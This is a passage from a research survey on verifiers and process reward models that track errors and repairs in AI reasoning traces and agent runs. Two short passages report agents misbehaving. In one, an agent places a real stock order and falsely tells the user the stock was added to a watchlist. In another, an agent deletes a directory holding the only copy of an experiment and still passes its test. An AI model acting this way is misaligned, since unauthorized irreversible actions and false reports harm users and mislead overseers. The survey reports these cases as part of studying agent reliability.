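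It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from detecting repairs, because the judge is prompted to decide whether the step is actually correct. The method therefore works partly by adding a judge's verdict to the rollout label. It also handles propagated errors differently from Yang and colleagues' rules, since the judge is instructed to look for flaws that originated in the step under review. The judge may well pass step 4 of the example, which subtracts correctly from a total that went wrong in step 3.

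ProcessBench would not detect that difference, because it scores only the first error. The solutions came from ordinary Qwen2.5 models, which don't write thinking traces. The experiments therefore show that the method stops a later repair from hiding an earlier mistake, but not whether the PRM gives the repair itself, such as step 5, a high score. Xie and colleagues also didn't use their PRM as a reward in reinforcement learning.

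### What the labels inherit from the judge

Both methods depend on a judge that can recognise a mistake, and estimates of how well models do this vary widely. Yang and colleagues asked trained annotators to review step judgments from three models. The annotators accepted 96.3% of the judgments from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. In tests by He and colleagues on DeltaBench, however, o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, had an F1 score of 27.0 for finding sections with errors, compared with 40.8 for GPT-4-turbo.

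The two figures measure different things. Yang and colleagues' annotators saw the judge's verdict and reasons, and it is easier to accept a plausible explanation than to find an error unaided. Their figure also covers every step, including the many that are plainly correct, while the DeltaBench score depends on finding the errors. The 96.3% therefore probably overstates how reliably o1 finds mistakes in long traces. He and colleagues also found that judges did worse on longer traces, and that DeepSeek-R1's score was 36% lower on its own traces than on those of other models. A model used both to write traces and to label them is therefore likely to miss many of its own mistakes.

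Yang and colleagues' judge also had the reference answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, tested how seeing this answer affects judges. They collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions and asked eight models to find the first false step, with and without the correct answer. Seeing the correct answer raised the share of flawed solutions that were flagged by 30 percentage points when the solution's final answer was wrong, but showed no sign of helping when the final answer was right. Eight of the flawed solutions with right answers contained an error that the solver had repaired or had made while exploring an idea. The judges flagged those eight 45% of the time without the reference answer and 36% of the time with it.

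Eight solutions are too few to establish that showing the judge the answer does harm. But a successful repair normally ends in the right answer, so these cases matter most for labelling repairs. A judge that is more lenient when the answer matches will tend to label steps 3 and 4 of the example 1, and the PRM would then learn that step 5 repaired nothing.

Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the judges false reference answers. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact step of the first error without a reference answer. When told that the solution's wrong answer was correct, the judges passed 98 of these solutions, compared with only two when they were given the true answer. The judges also saw sound solutions alongside a wrong reference answer, and the share they flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new flags, they blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. An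 error in an answer key can therefore lead judges to label correct steps as mistakes. Of the 99 questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a faulty reference answer.

Human labels would not remove all of this noise. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. Exploratory reasoning caused the most disagreement. The researchers settled on a rule that trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is.

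A common safeguard is to keep only the labels that independent sources agree on. Zhao and colleagues used two judges from different companies and sent their disagreements to human reviewers. The Qwen researchers kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But this filter can discard the traces that contain repairs. In the divisibility example, a good judge would place the first error at step 3, while rollouts from a completer that can repair the double count would probably find no error, so the trace would be discarded.

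## Which errors can a model recover from, and which are fatal?

Researchers use the words "recoverable" and "fatal" for errors in three ways. Sometimes "recoverable" means that a reader judges a small correction would fix the error without changing the overall approach. Sometimes it is a statistical finding that at least some of a model's attempts reach the right answer when it continues from a point near the error. When a model acts in the world, for example by placing an order, "recoverable" can mean that someone can undo the action.

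An error can be fatal in one of these senses and not in another. Step 3 of the divisibility example counts 25 numbers instead of 20. A mathematician would call that minor, because subtracting 5 fixes it, but it is fatal in practice for a model that never notices double counting. No step in written reasoning is irreversible, because a model can always take back a line it has written, although it can run out of tokens before it completes a repair.

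### Errors in a finished proof

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts with doctoral-level training annotate 888 proofs that language models had written for university-level problems. In their scheme, a fatal error is a serious flaw that breaks the whole argument, such as proving only one direction of an equivalence. A recoverable error is a local problem, such as a slip in notation or a small algebraic mistake, that a minor correction or some extra justification would fix without changing the main strategy.

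For each proof, annotators record the first fatal step and any recoverable steps before it, entering −1 where there are none, and explain their verdict in a comment. They don't have to list errors after the first fatal one, because the argument has already failed by then. The researchers preferred this to labelling only the first error because models' proofs often contain a trivial slip before the fatal flaw, and an annotator who stopped at the slip would miss the flaw.

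One proof is meant to show that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes two sign conventions for curvature, an error the annotators marked as recoverable. The error in step 9 is fatal because the proof concludes that the circle is shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. It has shown only that such a curve, if there is one, must be a circle.

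Whether an error is recoverable or fatal is a matter of judgement. In principle, one could fill the gap by adding a proof that a shortest curve exists, without changing the rest of the strategy, and that sounds like extra justification. The annotators presumably called the gap fatal because the missing argument is substantial and the conclusion depends on it. How much a recoverable error should count against a proof is also unclear. According to the annotation guide, such errors don't necessarily invalidate the argument, but under the scoring prompt a proof is correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A verifier that accepts a proof with one recoverable error therefore scores zero on it.

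In this scheme, "recoverable" means only that a reader could easily fix the error. The model itself left it in the finished proof.

### Restarting before the error or after it

Under the statistical meaning, researchers can estimate recoverability. As with a soft rollout label, a model continues several times from a prefix *h* of a trace, within a fixed token budget, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from *h*. If *h* stops just before the error, the estimate shows how easily the model could have avoided the error, while if *h* includes the error, it shows how often the model still succeeds after making it. In the divisibility example, a model might reach 40 in 60% of continuations after step 2 and in 30% of continuations after step 3. Many of the successful continuations after step 2 would never double count, so only the 30% is relevant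 to repair.

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) restarted a model from just before its errors. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and was given problems from AIME and AMC, an easier American competition. Google's Gemini 3 Pro judged whether each segment of the traces was valid, with human checks. Where an invalid segment followed a valid one, the researchers sampled new continuations from the end of the valid segment. They called a failure "locally recoverable" if at least one continuation reached the right answer, and more than 20% of the failed traces met this test.

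The model never saw its mistake in these restarts, so the result shows that the errors were avoidable, not that the model would have repaired them after writing them. The 20% is also hard to interpret because the main text doesn't give the number of continuations. A failure counts as recoverable if any continuation succeeds, as with a hard rollout label, so sampling more continuations can make many more failures count. If each continuation has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 15% with 8 continuations and 73% with 64.

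The test also can't prove that an error is fatal, however many continuations fail. One success proves that the model can still reach the right answer, but if eight continuations all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 31%, at the usual 95% confidence level. In the statistical sense, then, "fatal" means only that the model hasn't recovered from the error in any continuation observed so far.

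Over 85% of the failures in Zhu and colleagues' data began in the first 30% of the trace. The failed traces were also longer than the correct ones, so the model typically kept writing long after its error without fixing it. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that long deliberation after an early error rarely helps. But failed traces include only cases where no repair led to a correct answer, so they can't show how often repairs work.

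The number of tokens left also matters, because an error that a model could repair with 8,000 tokens left may be fatal with 1,000. GUARD, a method from Zhu and colleagues, intervenes when the model becomes unusually uncertain at the start of a step. It tries three short continuations, two of which begin with a phrase such as "Let me reconsider", and keeps the one with the least uncertainty. In the last fifth of a 10,000-token budget, GUARD ends the thinking as soon as the model is about to write "Wait". The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 51.3% to 59.8%. Without the forced ending, accuracy fell to 53.0%, probably because the model often kept reconsidering until it ran out of tokens.

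In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) compared restart points for agents, models that carry out tasks by operating software. They took desktop tasks that a 32-billion-parameter agent had failed and used a language model to identify the step where each attempt first went wrong. Restoring the computer to just before that step led to more successes than starting over, especially when the agent had only a few retries. As with Zhu and colleagues' restarts, the experimenters had removed the error before the agent continued.

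They also drove agents off course on purpose and let them carry on with the error in place. The agents rarely returned to a sound earlier state by themselves. A policy with explicit instructions to restore a particular state succeeded more than ten times as often, but it didn't have to notice the error or work out where to return to, which may be the hardest parts of a repair. Still, the same kind of error can look fatal or recoverable depending on the instructions.

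### Actions that cannot be undone

When an agent changes a database or deletes a file, the consequences remain even if it later admits the mistake. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that models had made in simulated environments, including customer service and personal apps. They saved the state immediately after each error so that different models could continue from the same point.

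Before testing any model, the researchers tried to establish whether each error could be fixed. They counted an error as fixable if they had fixed it themselves using permitted actions, and as impossible to fix if they could show from the environment's code that no available action would work. They found 57 errors fixable and 15 impossible to fix, and left 57 as unknown. The proofs of impossibility hold for any model, however capable, which could not be established from failed continuations alone. No model corrected any of the 15.

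Models often failed to correct fixable errors. Of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, 12 went uncorrected in every run. For the 37 fixable errors outside the personal-app environment, nine of the twelve models corrected none without a repair plan. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 43% without a plan and 81% with one. Telling models that they had made an error, or even which action was wrong, made little difference for most of them.

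Models sometimes corrected an error and still failed the task. With a plan, GPT-6.1-sol in 54% of cases corrected the error, finished the task and met the other requirements, such as telling the user about the mistake. Llama-3.3-70B corrected ten customer-service errors but completed none of the tasks.

Dokme and colleagues also looked for the point at which an error could no longer be fixed. They examined 30 runs state by state in an environment where agents respond to scripted requests. In nine runs, the error couldn't be fixed once the agent had made it. In 14, it could still be fixed at the end of the run, and in the other seven the researchers couldn't determine when or whether it became unfixable. A verifier that catches an error one step later would therefore be too late in the first nine runs, but the agent could still fix the error in the 14.

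In one of the nine, a user asked the agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no watchlist function at that point, so it placed an order for a share and told the user that the stock was on the list. The trading system can cancel an order but can't delete it, and its order counter only goes up, so the agent can't restore the original state. Whether an error counts as fatal here depends on how exactly the agent has to restore that state. Requiring an exact match is strict, since many users would be content with a cancelled order.

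Bang and colleagues point out that a screen can look identical in two states even when a hidden configuration file differs, so looks alone don't reliably show whether an agent has restored an earlier state. They count a state as restored only if it looks the same and repeating the original actions from there still completes the task. A verifier that reads only the agent's account of what it did can't make that check.

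An agent can also complete its task while doing permanent damage that the result doesn't show. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it found. It completed its task and passed the test, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Across 2,518 agent runs, they identified 65 unsafe actions and classed 75% of them as irreversible, although the two judge models they used often disagreed about which actions were unsafe.

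### How often agents recover

Human annotators marked the first mistake in each of Rahman and colleagues' agent runs, which covered software engineering, work in a computer terminal and data analysis in biology. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, and these counted as recoveries. In 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one.

Recovery varied widely between fields. Software-engineering agents recovered 72% of the time, even though in 76% of cases they overlooked the mistake when reasoning. Terminal agents were more likely to notice their mistakes but recovered only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback in software engineering, where a failing test or an error message exposes the mistake and a passing test confirms the fix. The tasks also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.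 The researchers describe these findings as directional because the samples were smaller than those for their main results.

They also measured how errors cluster, using what they call a stickiness ratio:

$$\text{stickiness} = \frac{P(\text{next step wrong} \mid \text{this step wrong})}{P(\text{next step wrong} \mid \text{this step correct})}$$

In software engineering, an agent's next step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one, a ratio of about 14. In terminal work, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%, a ratio of about 11. Some of this clustering may come from difficult stretches of a task, where an agent would make several mistakes even if no mistake caused another.

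A low stickiness ratio wouldn't necessarily mean that agents recover well. After a wrong step in software engineering, the next step is correct almost 60% of the time, but a correct step can leave the earlier mistake in place, as step 4 of the divisibility example does. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step was correct when judged alone. Judging each step separately therefore isn't enough to show whether an error remains.

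In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between a mistake and the end of a run, using 1,794 runs by coding agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, annotators marked three points: the decisive error, the first visible sign of trouble, and the point after which they saw no successful recovery. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first sign at about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, though in 239 runs it was more than ten.

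These figures make errors look more final than they are. "Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent didn't recover. In one run, a command to change directory failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a website in the wrong place. The annotators put the point of no recovery at step 6, but files can usually be moved, so the agent could probably still have fixed the mistake at step 23, when the first error message appeared. The one-step median also comes entirely from failed runs, which leaves out every error that an agent went on to repair.

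Among the 610 successful runs, 71% (about 433) included a recovery from at least one error, so roughly 27% of all runs with an error ended in success. Rahman and colleagues' 19% for terminal work comes from the same benchmark, but they defined mistakes differently and studied a different set of runs.

Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest limiting how long an agent spends on a repair, but the longer attempts may simply have involved harder errors, and a limit would also cut off slow repairs that would have worked. Successful and failed runs differed more sharply in how agents responded to signs of an error, which appeared in about three-quarters of both. The agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs, but it did so before the point of no recovery in only 37% of failed runs.

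The researchers also tested whether a model could recognise that point as it happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginning of a run and judged whether the agent had already passed it. Its positive judgments were correct 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed the point, and it typically gave no advance warning. Annotators who know how a run ended can label fatal errors much more easily than a verifier scoring a run in progress.

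### Labels that go out of date

The chance of recovering from an error depends on which model continues from it, whereas a step's correctness does not. Dokme and colleagues' results for three OpenAI models show how quickly that chance can change. Each model made three attempts to continue from each of 18 customer-service errors that had a demonstrated fix, or 54 attempts per condition.

| Model | Passed the task's test, no help | Corrected the error, no help | Corrected the error, with a plan |
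|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36 | 0 | 29 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50 | 27 | 49 |

GPT-5.5 corrected none of the 18 errors without help, so they would all look fatal if it were the only model tested. With the same errors and tools, GPT-6.1-sol corrected them in half of its attempts. A label that recorded only whether a later attempt passed the task's test would also mislead, because GPT-5.5 passed in 36 attempts without correcting a single error. Many errors that it never repaired would therefore look recoverable.

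A stale label can do harm in training or search. If a verifier has learned from an older model that a kind of error is fatal, it may discard partial traces that a newer model could have rescued. The newer model then gets less practice at repairing that kind of error. Fresh rollouts from the current model would avoid this if they used the same token budget and tools the model will have in practice, but they take a lot of compute. It would take less compute to keep permanent labels for where an error enters a trace and where a later step corrects it, and to estimate the chance of recovery only when a decision depends on it.

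Fixed labels make more sense for finished proofs, because nothing is left to continue and the verdict doesn't depend on the token budget or the model's ability to recover. If a proof fails to show that a shortest curve exists, the gap remains however capable the next model is. Current judges also do badly at distinguishing serious flaws from minor ones. When GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, judged Kong and colleagues' proofs, it rejected valid ones 95 times. In 94 of those cases it was too strict, often objecting to conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation.

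Kong and colleagues used their labels to train a 35-billion-parameter verifier and tested it on 94 unseen proofs. They scored verifiers by balanced F1, which combines accuracy on valid and invalid proofs. Rewarding the verifier only for the right verdict gave a score of 66.4. Rewarding it for finding the errors that the experts had marked raised this to 69.0, a small difference on so few proofs. Adding about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired with the help of the experts' suggestions taught the verifier to accept more valid proofs and raised the score to 79.1, compared with 70.6 for GPT-5.5.

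While a model is still writing its thinking trace, the chance of recovery can help to decide whether to let it continue. That chance no longer matters once the trace is complete, because the model has either repaired the error or left it unresolved. If the trace ends at 35, the double count in step 3 is unresolved, however easy it may have been to fix.

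## How can a verifier track errors being introduced and repaired?

A later step can repair an earlier error, so a verifier has to revise its verdict as the trace goes on. Gan and colleagues designed Reasoning State Propagation (RSP) to do this. It scores each step by the estimated probability that the reasoning at that point is valid (state G) rather than containing an unresolved error (state B).

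Two more probabilities describe the effect of step *t*. The break probability *a*ₜ is the chance that the step adds an unresolved error to reasoning that was valid. The repair probability *b*ₜ is the chance that the step corrects or replaces an existing error and makes the reasoning valid again. If *p*ₜ₋₁ is the probability that the reasoning was valid before the step, then afterwards it is

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-a_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,b_t$$

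The first term covers reasoning that was valid and stayed valid, and the second covers reasoning that contained an error until this step repaired it. The starting value is *p*₀ = 1, because a trace with no steps contains no errors.

The table applies the formula to the divisibility example, with invented values for *a* and *b*. The last column sets every *b* to zero, so no error can be repaired.

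| Step | *a* | *b* | Valid probability | Without repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 15 multiples of 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2. 10 multiples of 6 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 3. 25 in total | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4. 60 − 25 = 35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 5. "Wait", so 20 in total | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 6. 60 − 20 = 40 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At step 5, the chance that the reasoning was valid and stayed valid is 0.13 × 0.95, or about 0.13. The chance that it contained an error and step 5 repaired it is 0.87 × 0.90, or about 0.78. The chance that the reasoning is valid after step 5 is the sum, 0.91. If the verifier doesn't account for repair, the score can only fall, and the trace ends at 0.08 even though its answer is correct.

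Step 4 repairs nothing, but the score still rises slightly because its repair probability is 0.05 rather than zero. These small increases add up in a long trace. If 20 ordinary steps with *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.05 followed the error in step 3, the score would climb from 0.10 to about 0.57 with the error still in place. To avoid this, the verifier has to keep *b* very close to zero while an error remains unresolved.

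### How the verifier estimates the two probabilities

Gan and colleagues built RSP on Qwen3 models, mainly the one with 4 billion parameters. They insert two special tokens, one for breaks and one for repairs, after the question and after every step. At each of these tokens, the model computes a vector, a list of numbers that depends on all the text so far. A small neural network called a head estimates the probability *a*ₜ from the break token's vectors just before and just after step *t*. A second head estimates *b*ₜ from the repair token's vectors in the same way. The model produces all the probabilities in a single pass over the trace.

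The verifier learns from two kinds of labels. The step labels are human judgments from a fifth of PRM800K. The outcome labels come from AceMath-RM, a public dataset of solutions marked by whether the final answer is correct. Training uses three solutions with outcome labels for every one with step labels. The step loss is −log *p*ₜ for a step that annotators marked valid and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for one they marked invalid, where *p*ₜ is the verifier's score after step *t*. The outcome loss has the same form but uses only the score after the last step, *p*_T.

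Since *p*_T depends on every earlier *a* and *b*, the outcome loss trains the whole chain. Let *D*ₜ be how much likelier the trace is to end in state G if it is in G after step *t* than if it is in B. For a trace with a correct answer, the derivatives of the outcome loss ℓ are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\text{logit}(a_t)} = \frac{p_{t-1}\,a_t(1-a_t)}{p_T}\,D_t \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\,\text{logit}(b_t)} = -\frac{(1-p_{t-1})\,b_t(1-b_t)}{p_T}\,D_t$$

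where the logit is a head's raw output before its conversion to a probability. When *D*ₜ is positive, as it usually is, a correct answer lowers break probabilities and raises repair probabilities. An incorrect answer does the opposite.

In the worked example, the derivative for the break at step 3 is only 0.003, while the one for the repair at step 5 is −0.058, so the correct answer strengthens the repair and leaves the verdict on step 3 almost unchanged. With every *b* set to zero, which removes repair from the verifier, the derivative for step 3 is 0.90, about 300 times as large. The verifier can then fit the correct answer only by scoring step 3 as not a mistake, so outcome labels would train it to overlook errors that the model later fixed.

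Outcome labels cause a different problem for the lucky trace, which jumps from 35 to 40. If the verifier has detected the error in step 3, a label based on the correct final answer trains it toward treating the unexplained jump as a repair. Gan and colleagues chose AceMath-RM partly because its developers had filtered the solutions with a reward model, which should remove some such traces.

### What the repair head learned

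PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, so they do little to train the repair head. The formula multiplies *b*ₜ by the chance that an error already exists, which is close to zero until the first mistake. The head must therefore learn mostly from final answers.

Human labels for steps after an error are just as scarce for testing, so Gan and colleagues checked both heads on the roughly 10,000 step pairs that their judge model, Qwen3-32B, had labelled. The pairs covered all four transitions: G to G, G to B, B to B and B to G. Break scores were mostly low when the reasoning stayed valid and much higher when it became invalid. Among steps that followed an error, repair scores were generally higher when the reasoning became valid again than when it stayed invalid. Both heads therefore track changes in validity, at least as Qwen3-32B labels them.

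That comparison leaves out steps with nothing to repair, where repair scores can also be high. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly counts the four-digit numbers that contain a 2 or a 3, and several of its steps have repair scores between 0.83 and 0.91. These scores barely affect the valid probability, because the formula multiplies each one by a near-zero chance of an existing error. The product (1 − *p*ₜ₋₁)*b*ₜ is therefore a better indicator of repairs than *b*ₜ alone. In the worked example, the product is 0.78 at step 5 and 0.03 at step 6.

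Break scores are similarly ambiguous. In another example, a model evaluates a periodic function incorrectly in step 3, which has a break score of 0.90. Step 4 only adds zero to the wrong value, but its break score is 0.87. If the break score measured only new errors, it should be low for step 4. Both heads' scores seem to depend largely on whether the reasoning looks valid at the current step, regardless of whether it was valid before.

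Gan and colleagues' analysis also supports this. The formula is equivalent to *p*ₜ = *b*ₜ + κₜ*p*ₜ₋₁, where κₜ = 1 − *a*ₜ − *b*ₜ measures how much of the previous score carries over. The median κ in their trained model was 0.092, so if two traces differ by 0.5 in valid probability before a typical step, they differ by only about 0.05 after it. Step 4 in the invented numbers above has a κ of 0.85, so the trained verifier relies on its previous score far less than the table suggests. It can still take an old error into account because the heads' vectors depend on the full text, but it has to detect the error again at each step.

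A small κ also weakens the signal from the final answer, since *D*ₜ is the product of all the later κ values. Two steps with the median κ reduce the signal to less than 1%. Even so, blocking the outcome loss from reaching earlier steps lowered beam search accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. Steps with unusually large κ may carry most of the useful signal.

In one of the paper's two examples of recovery, a model looks for odd integers *k* with *k*² ≤ 161 and wrongly includes ±13, and the valid probability drops to 0.43. In the next step, the model works out the value that ±13 would give, finds that it breaks a condition in the question, and discards it, repairing the error without writing "wait". The valid probability then rises to 0.89.

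The other example is less clearly a recovery. In the simplification of 7√75/75, a step described as cancelling a common factor of 7 leaves the expression unchanged. The score falls to 0.40, then returns to 0.80 when the next step correctly simplifies √75. No later step used the false claim, so there was little to repair. Gan and colleagues count this as a recovery, but one could equally call the drop a false alarm.

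### What happens without repair

Gan and colleagues tested whether modelling repair helps by training and running a version with *b* fixed at zero. They also removed other parts of the design, one at a time. The table shows each version's change from full RSP in percentage points.

| Change | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | −0.8 | −3.3 | −1.3 | −2.2 |
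| One shared token for breaks and repairs | −0.9 | −2.5 | −2.3 | −1.6 |
| Only the vector after each step | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.6 | −3.1 |
| Outcome loss doesn't reach earlier steps | −0.5 | −6.7 | −4.0 | −1.2 |

Removing repair worsened every result, but usually no more than the other changes did. The largest loss was in beam search, as expected, because beam search compares unfinished traces and a verifier without repair can't raise the score of a trace that has just recovered. ProcessBench tests only whether a verifier finds the first error, so repair can help there only indirectly, by improving what the verifier learns from outcome labels.

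These averages cover all traces, including those without a repair. The step labels come from PRM800K's fairly short solutions, and the reinforcement learning experiment limited answers to 4,096 tokens. The benefit could be larger on long thinking traces, which contain more repairs, or smaller if the verifier fails to track earlier errors.

### Modelling only the first wrong state

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, propose Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), which has no route back from an error. It predicts *h*(*t*), the probability that step *t* enters a wrong state given that no earlier step did. The probability that the trace is still sound after step *t*, and the reward for that step, are

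$$S(t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr) \qquad\qquad r_t = \log\bigl(1-h(t)\bigr)$$

The formula for *S*(*t*) is the same as RSP's with every *b* set to zero. If *h* takes the values of *a* from the worked example, *S* follows the last column of the first table and ends at 0.08. The six rewards are −0.02, −0.02, −2.30, −0.11, −0.05 and −0.02. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a perfect repair gets a reward of at most zero, the same maximum as any other sound step, and can't offset the −2.30 from the mistake.

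Zhang and colleagues define a wrong state as one from which the trace can no longer reach the correct answer. By that definition, the mistake in step 3 of the example did not lead to a wrong state, because the trace still reached 40. CRM therefore aims to predict errors that prevent the model from reaching the correct answer, whereas RSP tracks unresolved errors. A well-trained CRM could give step 3 a low *h* if models usually fix this kind of mistake. The score would then stay high throughout and reflect neither the mistake nor its correction in step 5.

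The training data use the same definition. For a solution with a correct answer, the loss is −log *S*(*T*), where *T* is the last step, and it lowers *h* at every step. For an incorrect one, one loss lowers *S*(*T*) and another raises the probability that the first wrong state occurred at the labelled step. Those labels come from Math-Shepherd's rollouts, and no label marks where a later step corrects an error. Without the loss for the error's location, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 47.0% with 8 candidate answers to 38.2% with 128. With it, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same range.

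In the paper's case studies, CRM's score drops at the first error and stays low. Zhang and colleagues present this as a strength, and for those solutions it is, because every later step is wrong too. They also used CRM as a reward in reinforcement learning and found that expressions such as "wait" and "let's check" became more frequent as accuracy improved. This is consistent with the formula, because checking a step before relying on it can avoid a penalty, even if a later correction isn't rewarded. The count also includes words like "however", so it is weak evidence of how many mistakes the model fixed.

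Gan and colleagues trained a version of CRM on their own mixture of step and outcome labels. It averaged 61.8% in beam search with 8 continuations per partial trace, on MATH-500 and questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance examination. RSP scored 68.9% without repair and 72.2% with it. RSP without repair uses the same scoring formula as CRM, so about 7 of the 10 points between the two methods must come from other differences in design and training, and only about 3 from modelling repair.

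### Deleting what the model has withdrawn

Jia and colleagues propose a graph method that removes the statements a model has withdrawn and judges what remains. A statement is wrong if it is false or doesn't follow from its premises, and the graph is wrong if any statement in it is wrong. After each step, a program would rebuild the derivation and a PRM would estimate the probability *f* that it contains an error. If *f* falls, the step improved the reasoning, and if *f* rises, the step introduced an error or made one worse. If *f* barely changes, the step was neutral.

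Once step 5 of the example has replaced the wrong totals, what remains looks like a clean solution. The PRM therefore doesn't need to learn to recognize repairs, which helps because labelled repairs are so scarce. The program that builds the graph has to handle the hard part instead.

The rule that any wrong statement makes the whole graph wrong is strict, because a statement can be wrong without affecting the answer. Yeadon and colleagues classified the errors in 24 physics solutions that had correct answers. Eight were errors that the solver had repaired or made while exploring, seven were in supplementary claims, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the requested conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. Keeping only the statements that lead to the answer would remove the supplementary claims, but not the calculation slips.

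*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar working system for logic puzzles, arithmetic puzzles and planning tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model labels each step of a trace as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, verifying a result or pruning it. A conventional program then applies the operation to a tree of results. Pruning closes a result and everything derived from it. Because the program encodes the rules of the puzzle, it can check whether each result follows and whether a branch can still lead to a solution.

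In one trace, an 8-billion-parameter model splits a puzzle into two cases at step 66, contradicts the first case's assumption at step 90 and correctly abandons that case at step 112. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model (PRM) missed the contradiction and flagged the retraction as an error. Expert reviewers confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% of those the PRM flagged. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the PRM was made for mathematics and ARBOR can compute which moves are valid.

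Li and colleagues also found that models sometimes rejected a hypothesis that could still have led to the solution, and rarely returned to it. Jia and colleagues' rule would treat such a retraction as neutral, because deleting a correct statement doesn't make the remaining graph wrong, but the retraction can waste much of the trace. Li and colleagues found that models also resumed work from hypotheses they had already rejected, usually ones that really were dead ends, so a graph builder has to detect when a model returns to a deleted statement.

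ARBOR works only where a program can represent every state and check whether a solution is still possible. Li and colleagues say that this rules out mathematical proofs and most agent tasks. They tested only Qwen3 models and haven't yet used ARBOR's labels to train a model or guide one as it writes.

### When a step fixes only one of several errors

Suppose step 1 of the example had also miscounted the multiples of 4 as 14. The total in step 3 would be 24, and step 4 would leave 36. Step 5 would correct the double count and get 19, and step 6 would give the wrong answer, 41. Step 5 is still a good correction, but the miscount from step 1 remains.

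RSP has only one state for invalid reasoning, however many errors it contains. The reasoning is in state B before and after step 5, so *b*₅ should be zero and the score shouldn't change. Jia and colleagues' graph has the same problem, since it contains a wrong statement before and after the correction, so the step counts as neutral. Both results are correct about validity, but neither reflects the progress made in step 5. If a later step also fixed the miscount, that later step would get all the credit. In beam search, a partial trace that has fixed one of its two errors could score no higher than one that has fixed neither.

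Additional errors also lower the valid probability very little. In the worked example, the first error cuts it from 0.96 to 0.10, but a second error immediately afterwards, with the same *a* and *b*, would lower it only to about 0.06.

The scores may move a little more than this because verifiers are uncertain. Suppose the PRM that judges the graph is 80% sure of each error and treats the errors as independent. It would put the probability of at least one error in the graph at 96% before step 5 corrects one of them, and at 80% afterward. The correction would appear to help only because the PRM was unsure. If the PRM were certain of both errors, the probability would stay at 100%.

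Outcome labels make this harder for RSP to learn. In the original trace, the correct answer raises the repair probability of the sentence about double-counting the multiples of 12. In the version with the miscount, the wrong answer lowers it for almost the same sentence. The verifier can learn both probabilities only if it detects the mistake in step 1.

One could add a state for each number of unresolved errors, but training would then require labels that count the errors, which a final answer can't provide. A count would also treat all errors as equally important. *FoE* (2026) describes the errors in a trace as a forest, in which root errors give rise to further ones. In its experiments, when only the later errors were corrected by hand, the root kept producing new ones. Correcting the root slowed the spread, even after it had caused other errors. In the modified example, replacing 36 with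 another number wouldn't help while the 14 remained. To give credit for a partial repair, a verifier needs a record of which errors remain and which statements depend on them. ARBOR's tree provides this for puzzles, but RSP's single probability can't.

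## What do reward models trained on thinking traces reward?

RSP explicitly models repair, but it was trained on ordinary solutions. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a verifier for reasoning models on thinking traces, mainly from DeepSeek-R1. The PRM has 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, and it scores a thinking trace together with the final response, the tidy step-by-step solution that a reasoning model writes after thinking.

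### How existing PRMs handled thinking traces

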